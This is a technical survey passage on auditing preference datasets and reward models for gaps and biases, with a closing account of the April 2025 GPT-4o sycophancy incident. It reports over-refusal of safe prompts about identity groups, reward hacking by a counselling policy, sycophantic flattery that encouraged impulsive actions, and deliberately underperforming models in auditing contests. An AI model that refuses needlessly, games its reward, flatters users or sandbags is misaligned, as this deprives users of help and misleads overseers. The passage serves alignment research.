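| Method | What it needs besides scores | Main cost | What it produces | What it can miss |
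|---|---|---|---|---|
| REFORM | Good and bad policies with visible token probabilities | Several reward evaluations per token | Individual responses, sometimes garbled | Failures that need tokens the policy finds unlikely |
| reWordBench | Existing comparisons | Low | A loss of accuracy for each named change | Anything not on the list |
| *One Bias After Another* | Questions with known answers | Low | A measured bias for each named property | Unlisted biases and open-ended tasks |
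| RATE | A rewriting model | Two rewrites per response | The average effect of a named property | Side effects that depend on the direction of the rewrite |
| RewardExplainer | A rewriting model and an explainer to train | Many rewrites, then fine-tuning | Descriptions in plain language | Behaviours that don't differ between the responses it sees |

Fixed tests are a sensible place to start, since they take few resources to run and leading reward models still fail them. For finding and correcting unknown biases, RewardExplainer is usually more useful than REFORM, because a description such as "repeats the user's details" applies to many responses at once. REFORM is better for failures that are hard to describe, if somebody checks the labels.

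Rewriting can also miss failures, because an edited response stays close to the original. If every response in the pool gives the same bad medical advice, changing the length or tone of those responses won't reveal that the reward model overrates the advice. REFORM can generate new responses, but only ones that its policies make likely. All these methods also need a trained reward model, whereas auditing the comparisons directly does not.

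## Searching a preference dataset for missing regions

A developer can audit a preference dataset before training any model on it, while there is still time to collect more labels. This kind of audit can show which prompts, responses and people the labels leave out, but not which responses a reward model will overrate.

### Comparing the dataset with expected use

The simplest audit is a count:

1. Define the expected use, ideally with a random sample of real prompts.
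2. Generate fresh responses to those prompts with the current policy.
3. Sort the prompts by topic and language, and the responses by length and by behaviour, such as refusing or agreeing with the user.
4. Sort the dataset's comparisons the same way.
5. Divide each group's share of use by its share of the comparisons, and read the examples in the groups with the highest ratios.

The result is a coarse version of the coverage ratio, for groups instead of single responses. Take a dataset of 50,000 comparisons:

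| Group | Share of use | Share of comparisons | Ratio | Comparisons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General questions | 45% | 50% | 0.9 | 25,000 |
| Coding | 30% | 35% | 0.9 | 17,500 |
| Writing | 17% | 14.8% | 1.1 | 7,400 |
| Health questions in Spanish | 8% | 0.2% | 40 | 100 |

An ordinary accuracy test would probably miss the thin group in the last row. If a reward model is 75% accurate on the other groups and 55% accurate on the thin group, its overall accuracy is 74.96% on the dataset and 73.4% in use. A 5% held-out sample would contain about five comparisons from the thin group, far too few to tell 55% from 75%.

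The number of comparisons matters as well as the share. In a dataset of 5 million, 0.2% would be 10,000 comparisons, which might be plenty. Even 100 might be enough if the reward model can apply what it learned from health answers in English.

*When Data is the Algorithm* (Djuhera, Ahmed et al., 2025) made such a count for open DPO datasets, using Llama 3.3 70B to sort every prompt into one of 12 task categories. In the four general datasets, requests for information made up 37% to 51% of the prompts, while editing, role play, brainstorming and planning made up 2% to 6% each. The paper calls these four categories underrepresented, but it compares the datasets with one another and not with a record of use, so the low shares may match how often users ask for such help.

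Their results also show that a larger share doesn't guarantee a better policy. Mathematics made up 29% of the ORPO dataset and 17% of the TuluDPO dataset. Policies trained on TuluDPO did better on the harder of two mathematics tests and slightly worse on the easier one.

Labels such as "Spanish" can hide what a group contains. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) describes text that looks like native writing but was machine-translated from English, and separate datasets that relabel the same text. A developer who adds up the sizes of those datasets would count that text twice. A collection may also cover a type of harm in English but omit it in another language, so the developer has to count examples for each combination of language and topic.

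Topic and language may not capture the situation that matters either. A dataset could have thousands of health questions but hardly any from users who insist on a false claim. To study sycophancy, *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) sorts conversations by whether the user's claims are valid and how open the user seems. The three datasets it covers differ substantially in the validity of users' claims. Chatbot Arena, a public site where users vote between two chatbots' answers, has the largest share of users with low openness.

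### Distance to the nearest labelled example

Counting requires a list of groups, and nobody can list every kind of response in advance. With embeddings, the developer can search for gaps without such a list. The developer embeds each new response from the policy and measures its distance to the nearest response in the dataset. Responses with no close neighbour may come from a region the dataset is missing.

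Distances within the dataset can supply a threshold. Suppose 5% of its responses are at a distance of more than 0.3 from the nearest response to a different prompt. If 20% of the policy's responses are that far from the nearest response in the dataset, unfamiliar responses are four times as common in the policy's output as in the dataset.

A short distance is weaker evidence, because embeddings mostly reflect the subject of a text, and annotators may have judged something else about it. For example, give each answer three coordinates, for subject, politeness and safety. The dataset compares a polite answer about a medicine, at (5, 1, 1), with a curt one, at (5, 0, 1). Two new pairs then need checking:

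| New pair | Coordinates | Distance to the dataset | Difference within the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe and unsafe doses of the same medicine | (5, 1, 1) and (5, 1, 0) | 0 and 1 | (0, 0, 1) |
| Polite and curt answers about baking | (0, 1, 1) and (0, 0, 1) | 5 and 5 | (0, 1, 0) |

The distance test flags the baking answers and passes the unsafe dose. Subtracting one response's embedding from the other's removes their shared subject and shows what a comparison tests. The baking answers differ only in politeness, a difference of (0, 1, 0). The labelled pair has the same difference, so its label already provides information about the baking answers. No label provides information about safety, so the test should have flagged the unsafe dose instead.

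Real embeddings don't divide so neatly into coordinates, and some leave out the property that matters. In *What's in My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) excluded questions with objectively correct answers from their audit, partly because text embeddings are unlikely to encode correctness.

### Behaviours that the data never contrast

A dataset can contain thousands of examples of a behaviour and still provide no evidence about whether people like it. The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on the difference between the two responses, so a behaviour that appears in both of them cancels out. Suppose 10,000 comparisons contain two behaviours, each in 20% of the responses:

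| Behaviour | In both responses | In one response | In neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bulleted list | 500 | 3,000 | 6,500 |
| Religious comfort | 2,000 | 0 | 8,000 |

If lists are unrelated to every other feature and annotators are nearly evenly split, the reward for a list can be estimated from the 3,000 contrasts with a standard error of about 0.04. For religious comfort, a reward of −5 fits the labels exactly as well as a reward of 5. Counting responses would miss this difference and make the two features look equally well covered.

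An audit should therefore count the pairs that differ in a behaviour, and check whether something else, such as length, always differs with it.

Zhang, Milli and colleagues found in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) that the usual way of generating responses leaves out contrasts that matter to many people. They surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person chose among four responses to everyday chatbot prompts, and the researchers selected three of the four to represent two opposing values and a balance between them. The opposing values were either secular and traditional, or self-expression and survival (economic and physical security).

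People's choices varied widely within every country. Almost all the English responses from 21 language models leaned toward secular values and self-expression, a range that covered only 41% of people's scores. When a model generated four responses independently, at least one expressed traditional values only 15% of the time on average, and at least one expressed survival values 30% of the time. Sampling at a higher temperature didn't reliably help.

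Asking one model to write four responses "that represent diverse values" raised these figures to 60% and 53%. Zhang and colleagues call this negatively correlated sampling, because each response makes another of the same kind less likely.

### Extracting the contrasts automatically

Movva and colleagues call the properties that differ within pairs a dataset's measurable preferences, and those that predict the labels its expressed preferences. Their method finds both without a prepared list:

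1. Embed the two responses in each pair and subtract one embedding from the other.
2. Train a sparse autoencoder on the differences. This small network learns to rebuild each difference from a few of 32 features, about four on average.
3. Show a language model five pairs in which a feature is strong, and have it describe what separates the responses.
4. Have another model apply that description to 300 other pairs, and keep it only if its judgements correlate significantly with the feature.
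5. Estimate how much each remaining feature changes a response's chance of winning, for responses of equal length.

The first four steps use no labels, so a developer can check what a set of candidate pairs would measure before paying anyone to judge them.

Movva and colleagues applied the method to seven datasets. Annotators for two of them, PRISM and Community Alignment (from Zhang and colleagues), had the same instruction to start conversations about values. PRISM's pairs were sampled from 21 models and differ mainly in style, tone and whether the model engages with the question. Community Alignment's pairs come from the diversity prompt and differ more in content, such as whether they recommend luxury or budget options.

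The labels also point in different directions. These are some of the largest effects:

| Dataset | What one response does | Change in win rate | Share of pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14% | 23% |
| PRISM | Declines to give an opinion on a controversial topic | −14% | 20% |
| Chatbot Arena | Refuses the request | −31% | 16% |
| Community Alignment | Emphasizes sustainability | −34% | 13% |

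The last row shows a subtler gap. Movva and colleagues read the examples and found that sustainability was irrelevant to the prompts. This is a more likely explanation than hostility to environmentalism, since three-quarters of Community Alignment's annotators describe themselves as politically centre or left. The dataset therefore compares responses with and without sustainability mostly on prompts where the subject is out of place, and a reward model could learn to penalize it even when a user asks about it.

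Predicting the labels from the features achieved 67% of a fine-tuned reward model's improvement over chance, and 84% of the full embeddings' improvement. Annotators explained some of their choices in Community Alignment. Of those explanations, 60% matched at least one of the pair's active features, compared with 33% for inactive features.

The method can describe only differences that the data contain, which limits its use in finding gaps. A developer has to notice that an expected contrast is missing from the list, and it may be missing just because it is rare. With 32 features, the researchers found 24 distinct ones in Community Alignment, and with 128 they found 72. They also removed non-English prompts, so this version of the audit would discard the Spanish health questions.

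*Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) works from the labels instead. A language model reads individual comparisons and proposes principles that would explain each choice, such as "select the more polite output". An algorithm groups similar principles and keeps one from each group. A language model then applies each remaining principle to the dataset, and the method keeps those that predict more labels correctly than incorrectly.

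The final list of principles can be tested by having a model follow it to reproduce labels the model hasn't seen. Findeis and colleagues reversed the human choices in AlpacaEval's data to create preferences that a language model wouldn't guess. A model following principles extracted from 324 comparisons agreed with 61% of the reversed labels, compared with 34% for the same kind of model without the principles.

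By default, the method drops any principle that is relevant to less than 10% of the data, which would remove everything specific to a group with 0.2% of the comparisons. A developer can avoid this by running the method on that group alone. In another version of the test, 65 comparisons raised agreement from 27% to 66%, so 100 might be enough. Movva and colleagues report that their method finds more than 1.5 times as many significant preferences as *Inverse Constitutional AI*, including one it missed, the preference against refusals in Chatbot Arena.

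### An audit of the Helpful and Harmless dataset

Reading the examples can reveal problems that none of these counts would. In *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) audited HH-RLHF, which has a helpful part and a harmless part. For the helpful part, workers wrote prompts asking for advice or assistance. For the harmless part, they were given no definition of harm. They wrote prompts to provoke harmful responses, then marked the more harmful of two responses.

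The researchers read about 4,200 of the responses that workers had preferred in the harmless part:

| Preferred response | Share |
|---|---|
| Declined for safety reasons or explained the harm | 11.8% |
| Failed to answer, for example by repeating the question or writing nonsense | 44.5% |
| Harmful, but less so than the alternative | 43.7% |

This part of the dataset seems to cover topics well, including theft, drugs, violence and privacy, but the preferred response is seldom a good refusal. A policy can reduce its loss by learning to seem confused. A GPT-2 model trained on the whole dataset used the word "sorry" in 20% of its responses, compared with 0.1% for one trained on the helpful part alone. Only one researcher read each conversation, so the exact shares are uncertain.

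Words such as "Muslim" and "Jewish" are also more common in the harmless part, while "old" and "young" are more common in the helpful part. After training on all of HH-RLHF with DPO, the GPT-2 model refused 92% of safe prompts that mentioned African Americans and 20% of those that mentioned older people. The dataset contains plenty of text about some of these groups, but it appears to have too few ordinary questions about them in which a useful answer is preferred to a refusal.

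To test this explanation, Chehbouni and colleagues removed every comparison whose prompt contained one of 50 identity terms and trained three models again:

| Model | Safe prompts refused, all data | After removal | Unsafe prompts refused, all data | After removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | 33.7% | 23.2% | 61.2% | 49.2% |
| OPT 2.7B | 26.0% | 21.4% | 62.5% | 59.3% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 16.0% | 17.2% | 44.2% | 39.3% |

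The association with identity terms probably explains some of the unnecessary refusals in two of the models. All three also refused fewer unsafe prompts, so part of the change may come from having less safety data. The researchers chose older models with little safety training, and a newer model may not pick up the same association.

### Missing people

A dataset can cover every topic and still represent few people. Zhang and colleagues compare three datasets:

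| | HH-RLHF | PRISM | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 169,352 | 27,172 | 233,319 |
| Annotators | 115 | 1,500 | 3,603 |
| Comparisons not in English | 0% | 1% | 66% |
| Identifies each label's annotator | No | Yes | Yes |

HH-RLHF averages about 1,470 comparisons per annotator, so one person's habits can affect many labels. The dataset doesn't identify who gave each label, so outsiders can't check whether a few people judged most of one topic. With identifiers, a developer can count the annotators within each group of prompts. If two people gave all 100 labels on Spanish health questions, another thousand labels from the same two would do little to represent Spanish speakers.

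Recruiting more varied annotators won't help if the responses they compare don't differ in ways they care about. PRISM recruited a demographically varied group, but gave them few choices between responses reflecting secular and traditional values.

Another approach is to check the trained reward model for groups of people whose views are missing. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, gave seven open reward models multiple-choice questions from American opinion surveys. The models scored each answer, and a softmax turned the scores into shares that add up to 1. Elle then measured how closely these shares matched the answers of 60 demographic groups.

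The seven models ranked the groups similarly, with an average correlation of 0.67. The models were closest to people from the American South and people with less formal education. Telling them which group to represent barely changed the results.

These rankings are weak evidence about who labelled the data. If a reward model gives every answer nearly the same score, its shares are almost equal, and it will look closest to whichever group is most evenly divided, whatever that group believes. The rankings could also reflect opinions from pretraining. Elle collected most of the results in 2024 from models that are now old, and did not train any policies with them.

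### Whether filling a gap improves the policy

Zhang and colleagues ran the most direct test. They used prompts from PRISM with three sets of responses: independent samples from one model, the original responses from 21 models, and responses from one model with the diversity prompt. GPT-4o labelled each set by choosing the response closer to a given kind of values, such as traditional values. They then fine-tuned Llama models on each set and had GPT-4o compare the fine-tuned models with the originals.

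With either set of independent samples, the fine-tuned policies expressed the chosen value more than the original model did only about half the time, close to chance. With the diverse responses, the rate was about 70% to 90%. It rose even for secular values, which were already common in the other two sets. This fits the argument about contrasts, because a choice between two secular responses provides little evidence that anyone prefers secular ones.

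The experiment shows that filling the gap lets a policy learn a preference it otherwise couldn't, but not that users would like the result. GPT-4o provided both the labels and the final judgments. On a hand-labelled test, it chose correctly 86% of the time between secular and traditional values, and 78% of the time for the other pair.

Other evidence is less direct. Djuhera and colleagues built a mixture of five datasets that is 30% smaller than TuluDPO and beats it on key benchmarks. They filtered for prompt quality and consistent labels as well as for useful tasks, so the gain may not come from better coverage alone. *BridgeAlign* (2026) adds comparisons in the humanities and social sciences across 14 domains. Its gains for an 8-billion-parameter model mostly levelled off after about 51,000 comparisons, and the paper leaves open whether the data were redundant or needed to vary in something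 other than subject matter.

No 2026 study appears to have run the full test of auditing a dataset to find a gap, filling it with human labels, and comparing the resulting policy with one trained on the same number of additional labels chosen at random.

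## Turning audit findings into new comparisons

An audit finding only shows where to look. Before it can improve a reward model, a developer has to:

1. Confirm that the failure is real and repeats.
2. Decide which contrast between responses would correct it.
3. Write varied examples of that contrast.
4. Label them.
5. Choose their share of the training data.
6. Retrain the reward model.
7. Test it again with unseen prompts and a different search method.

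Fein and colleagues tested five reward models, and all of them tended to score a wrong answer higher when it came without a hedge such as "I'm not sure".

### Confirming the failure

Controlled rewriting can confirm this failure. The developer takes 50 or 100 questions with known answers, writes one wrong answer to each question in both a confident and a hedged form, and counts how often the confident form scores higher.

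Confirmation matters most when a language model did the auditing, because such auditors raise false alarms. In *Distill to Detect* (2026), researchers hid biases in language models and had an auditor look for them. In about 25% of sessions, the auditor reported a bias in favour of nuclear energy that nobody had planted. If each session had an independent 25% chance of this error, a developer who ran ten sessions and acted on anything reported even once would act on this false finding 94% of the time.

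The paper instead counts how many independent sessions find the same bias. That helps, but this false alarm was quite repeatable and appeared with two models. Running the same audit on a model without the suspected fault would show how often the auditor reports it anyway.

### Choosing contrasts that don't reverse the bias

The obvious correction is a set of comparisons in which a hedged wrong answer beats a confident wrong one. If the developer adds nothing else, the reward model can fit them by penalizing confidence everywhere. Here are made-up rewards for four answers to "What is the capital of Australia?":

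| Answer | Before | Confidence always penalized | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| "It's Canberra." | 2.5 | −0.5 | 2.0 |
| "I'm not sure, but I think it's Canberra." | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| "I'm not sure, but I think it's Sydney." | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| "It's Sydney." | 1.5 | −1.5 | −1.0 |

At first, a confident answer of Sydney ranks above a hedged answer of Canberra. After the one-sided correction, a hedged answer of Sydney ranks above a confident answer of Canberra, which is no better. The last column shows the order that Fein and colleagues consider ideal.

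To reach it, the developer also needs comparisons in which confidence is justified. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, train on both contrasts at once. They take a preferred response $y_c$ and a rejected one $y_r$ from existing data, and append either a high confidence score $h$ or a low one $l$ to each. The loss is

$$-\log\sigma\big(r(y_c,h)-r(y_c,l)\big)\;-\;\log\sigma\big(r(y_r,l)-r(y_r,h)\big)$$

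The first term favours high stated confidence on the good response, and the second favours low stated confidence on the bad one. Leng and colleagues fine-tuned an existing reward model this way and used it to train Llama 3 8B. On school mathematics, the average gap between the policy's stated confidence and its accuracy was 6.4 points smaller than with ordinary PPO, and accuracy was 2.7 points higher.

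A reward model can satisfy both terms only if it can distinguish good responses from bad ones. Where it can't, it can only use confidence, and the mix of comparisons determines how it rewards that confidence. With equal numbers of each contrast, the best fit ignores confidence. If 80% of the comparisons favour doubt, the best fit gives confidence a reward of $\log(0.2/0.8)$, or −1.39, even on questions that the policy can answer well.

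The examples should also vary in subject, length and wording, or the reward model may learn only to reward the phrase "I'm not sure". *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) adds a safeguard by pairing two answers with a question that neither addresses and labeling them a tie. This trains the model to reward bullet points or a confident tone only when the answer is relevant.

Many repairs are one-sided. For example, He et al. add the suspected bias only to rejected responses. This is reasonable for padding, which is rarely wanted, but riskier for confidence or lists, which are often appropriate.

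### Who should assign the labels

When answers are checkable, the developer can write an error deliberately and so already knows the label. Leng and colleagues also label automatically, but they assume that the preferred response in each old comparison is good. If both responses are wrong, their loss rewards confidence in the less bad one. They reduce this risk by keeping only pairs whose scores are far apart. Adv-RM and REFORM also rely on assumptions about quality to label automatically.

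Hedging is too weak a sign of error to use as a label. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75% of language models' wrong answers contained no hedge. Hedged answers were wrong 64% of the time, compared with 40% for unhedged answers, so a rule that treated hedged answers as wrong would miss most errors and reject many correct answers.

Wording and presentation can mislead people too. In an experiment in *Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026), participants accepted 59% of an AI partner's wrong contributions when it stated them plainly and 34% when it hedged only those. They accepted 79% of the correct ones, so plain wording gave errors much of the credibility of correct answers. Evaluators in *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) tended to favour dense answers with many references, whether or not the references were credible.

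Careful work doesn't fully solve this. *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025) reports a review of 108 annotations in which people had marked and classified problems in a text. Reviewers judged only 45% correct, about the same as for language models, though some of the others were partly right. None of these studies measured how often people choose the wrong response in a comparison, so the 59% is a reason for caution but not an estimate of label error.

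Language model judges make different mistakes. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) wrote pairs of responses that differed mainly in one property. For each property, they collected three human judgements on each of 100 pairs. Language model judges preferred the more sycophantic response about 75% to 85% of the time, while people preferred it about half the time. Trained reward models preferred the longer response 60% of the time, compared with 34% for people.

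So people look like the safer source of labels for padding and flattery, but they need a reference answer or time to check if they are to catch a polished factual error. They should also not know who or what wrote each response, because *Label Over Logic?* (2026) reports that source labels influence people's judgements of faulty arguments more than language models' judgements. The paper also finds that people and models make different errors, which is a reason to use both and send their disagreements to an expert.

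A developer who labels automatically can still have an expert check 100 randomly chosen labels. If three are wrong, the true error rate is probably between 1% and 9%.

### How many targeted comparisons

Bharadwaj and colleagues also tried to remove the biases they had measured. They inserted each property into rejected responses and fine-tuned four existing reward models on the results. The table shows changes in percentage points, averaged over the models, with 95% intervals in brackets:

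| Property | Targeted pairs | Preference for the property | Disagreement with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | 1,000 | −29.8 | −22.7 (−36.0 to −9.4) |
| Jargon | 750 | −25.8 | −17.0 (−31.1 to −2.9) |
| Length | 1,000 | −15.2 | −3.4 (−17.8 to 11.0) |
| List structure | 750 | −10.0 | +4.7 (−5.4 to 14.9) |
| Sycophancy | 500 | −7.9 | +3.8 (−11.0 to 18.7) |

The researchers attribute the last two results to overcorrection. Before the repair, the reward models favoured lists about as often as people did and sycophancy slightly less often, so there was no excess to remove. Both intervals include zero, so the repair may not have done any harm. If it did, the number of pairs probably wasn't the main cause, because sycophancy had the fewest. A developer can avoid unneeded corrections like these by measuring people's preferences first.

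Targeted pairs also made up 75% to 100% of the fine-tuning data, since only the jargon and structure runs included other data (250 ordinary comparisons each). Average scores on RewardBench still barely changed.

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) tried a much larger repair for a model that acts as a mental-health counsellor. They had listed 20 behaviours that a policy used to raise its reward, such as asking several questions at once. They then added about 15,000 pairs to the original dataset of about 30,000. Each new pair had a high-scoring response free of these behaviours and a rejected response containing at least one.

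Retraining barely changed the reward model's test accuracy, which went from 78.5% to 78.6%. When the researchers trained a policy on the retrained model, reward hacking happened again. The reward kept rising while scores on a separate counselling benchmark first rose and then fell.

At least four of the 15 new exploits closely match old ones, including stacked questions and menus of options, although Baldo and colleagues describe the new exploits as mostly different. So thousands of targeted pairs didn't fully remove even the behaviours they were aimed at. One new behaviour with no earlier match was the very short reply, such as "Night." Many of the original 20 exploits were forms of padding, so the repair may have taught the reward model to prefer shorter replies. Baldo and colleagues didn't test this explanation, but Fein and colleagues found the same kind of reversal in reward models whose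 developers had tried to remove a bias toward length.

Fein and colleagues also have the clearest evidence on how strong a correction should be, though they edited activations instead of adding data. They removed a direction associated with confidence at different strengths and measured the correlation between the confidence level a reward model favoured and whether it had picked the right answer. Removing the direction at full strength raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 for one model but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 for another. The first model's correlation fell to 0.01 at one and a half times full strength, and the second's stayed at 0.35 at half strength.

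One share of targeted data is therefore unlikely to suit every reward model. Bukharin and colleagues got the best results with about 1,000 comparisons, but that was for their data and their attack. A developer could train versions with 0, 250, 1,000 and 4,000 targeted pairs and test each on held-out questions. For the confidence repair, there are too many targeted pairs once the reward model starts to prefer hedged correct answers to confident correct ones.

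Baldo and colleagues conclude that developers should also correct the reward while the policy trains. Every five steps, their system has a language model read 32 recent responses and write a penalty for any undesirable behaviour that the reward model seems to favour. A judge then subtracts 0.5 from a response's reward for each penalty that applies. Late in training, the policy trained with penalties scored 3.84 on the counselling benchmark, compared with 3.39 without them. The system can only react to behaviour that has already appeared, so it doesn't replace an audit before training.

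### What a clean retest shows

Suppose the developer tests the repaired reward model on 300 random prompts and finds no failures. If the true failure rate were $p$, the chance of this result would be $(1-p)^{300}$. Setting that to 5% gives

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/300} \approx 1\%$$

so the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 1%. A rough shortcut is 3 divided by the number of prompts, which means that a bound of 0.1% takes about 3,000 clean tests. A system that answers a million prompts a day could have a 1% failure rate, and thus 10,000 failures a day, and still pass the smaller test one time in 20.

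The bound applies only to the distribution that the prompts came from. If 8% of them are health questions in Spanish, the 300 prompts contain about 24, and 24 clean results give a looser bound of 12% for that group. The calculation also assumes that the checker catches every failure. If the checker misses 30% at random, the overall bound rises to about 1.4%.

An adversarial search can't supply this kind of number. If it finds 40 failures in 1,000 attempts, the failures are real, but 4% is the search's success rate, which could be far above or below the failure rate in ordinary use. If it finds none, that shows only that this search no longer works with this budget.

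That is a particular problem after a repair, because the new comparisons came from the same search. A developer who found confident wrong answers by rewriting should retest with guided decoding or a trained adversary, on subjects and phrasings absent from the new data. Changing the method matters because Tamber and colleagues found that defences against one attack often fail against another.

### Planting faults to measure what an audit misses

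A developer can estimate how much an audit misses by planting known faults and having someone else look for them. *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model* (2026) did this with 24 flawed models that predict medical outcomes. A language model that could query the models but not look inside them audited each one three times and found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs. The three runs on each model always agreed, so the result is effectively 23 of 24 flaws found, with a 95% interval of 80% to 99% for the detection rate. The language model missed only the smallest reversal in the test.

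Audits of language models do worse. *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West et al., 2026) describes a contest in which teams looked for 52 reward-model biases planted in a language model. Some teams failed even after tens of hours of work. In another contest, auditors tried to identify which of five models were deliberately underperforming and classified only one correctly.

Kocher and colleagues' own method compares a fine-tuned model with its original version on ordinary text and lists the tokens that fine-tuning made more likely. One pass, without any hint about what to look for, found tokens related to about a third of the planted biases. An auditor still has to work out from these tokens what each bias is.

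Audits also find some types of fault more easily than others. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), an auditing agent found planted racial biases most easily and age biases least easily. Access to the models' internals helped the agent find racial biases but made it worse at finding age biases. For one model with an age bias, the agent's score on a 5-point scale fell from 3.1 to 1.0 when the agent could steer the model's activations.

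All of these tests used faults planted in models, not gaps planted in preference data. To test a dataset audit, a developer could copy the dataset, delete every comparison of one kind or reverse the labels on those comparisons, and see whether the auditors notice. If the auditors find 80% of the planted gaps and 12 real ones, they may have missed about three real ones. This estimate assumes that real gaps are as easy to find as planted ones, which is optimistic. Kocher and colleagues cite an argument that models fine-tuned on one narrow subject are unrealistically easy to diagnose.

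### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it on 28 April. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this behaviour got through testing.

The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and recent information. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that user ratings probably amplified the problem because people sometimes favour agreeable answers. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.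 It calls its explanation an early assessment and reports no experiment that tests the changes separately, so it isn't clear how much the ratings contributed.

Offline evaluations looked fine, and in A/B tests, which gave the new model to a small share of users, people seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and didn't name sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy before, but its launch evaluations didn't test for it. It trusted the users' response over the testers' unease, and later called this the wrong decision.

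Adding more users to the A/B test probably wouldn't have helped. The test relied partly on the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that the update had added to training, so a model that had learned to please users would score well on it. The only independent evidence was the testers' unease, an unconfirmed audit finding that a targeted test could have settled. OpenAI could have asked the model the same questions with users taking opposite sides and checked whether it agreed with both. If it did, fixing the problem would have required comparisons in which the model rightly agrees with the user as well as ones in which it rightly disagrees.

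OpenAI updated the model's system prompt late on Sunday 27 April to limit the harm, then spent about 24 hours restoring the previous version. It said it would add sycophancy tests to its launch process and give more weight to hands-on testing. It also planned to let some users volunteer to try models before release, and committed to blocking a launch over behaviour problems even when the only evidence is qualitative and the A/B tests look good.
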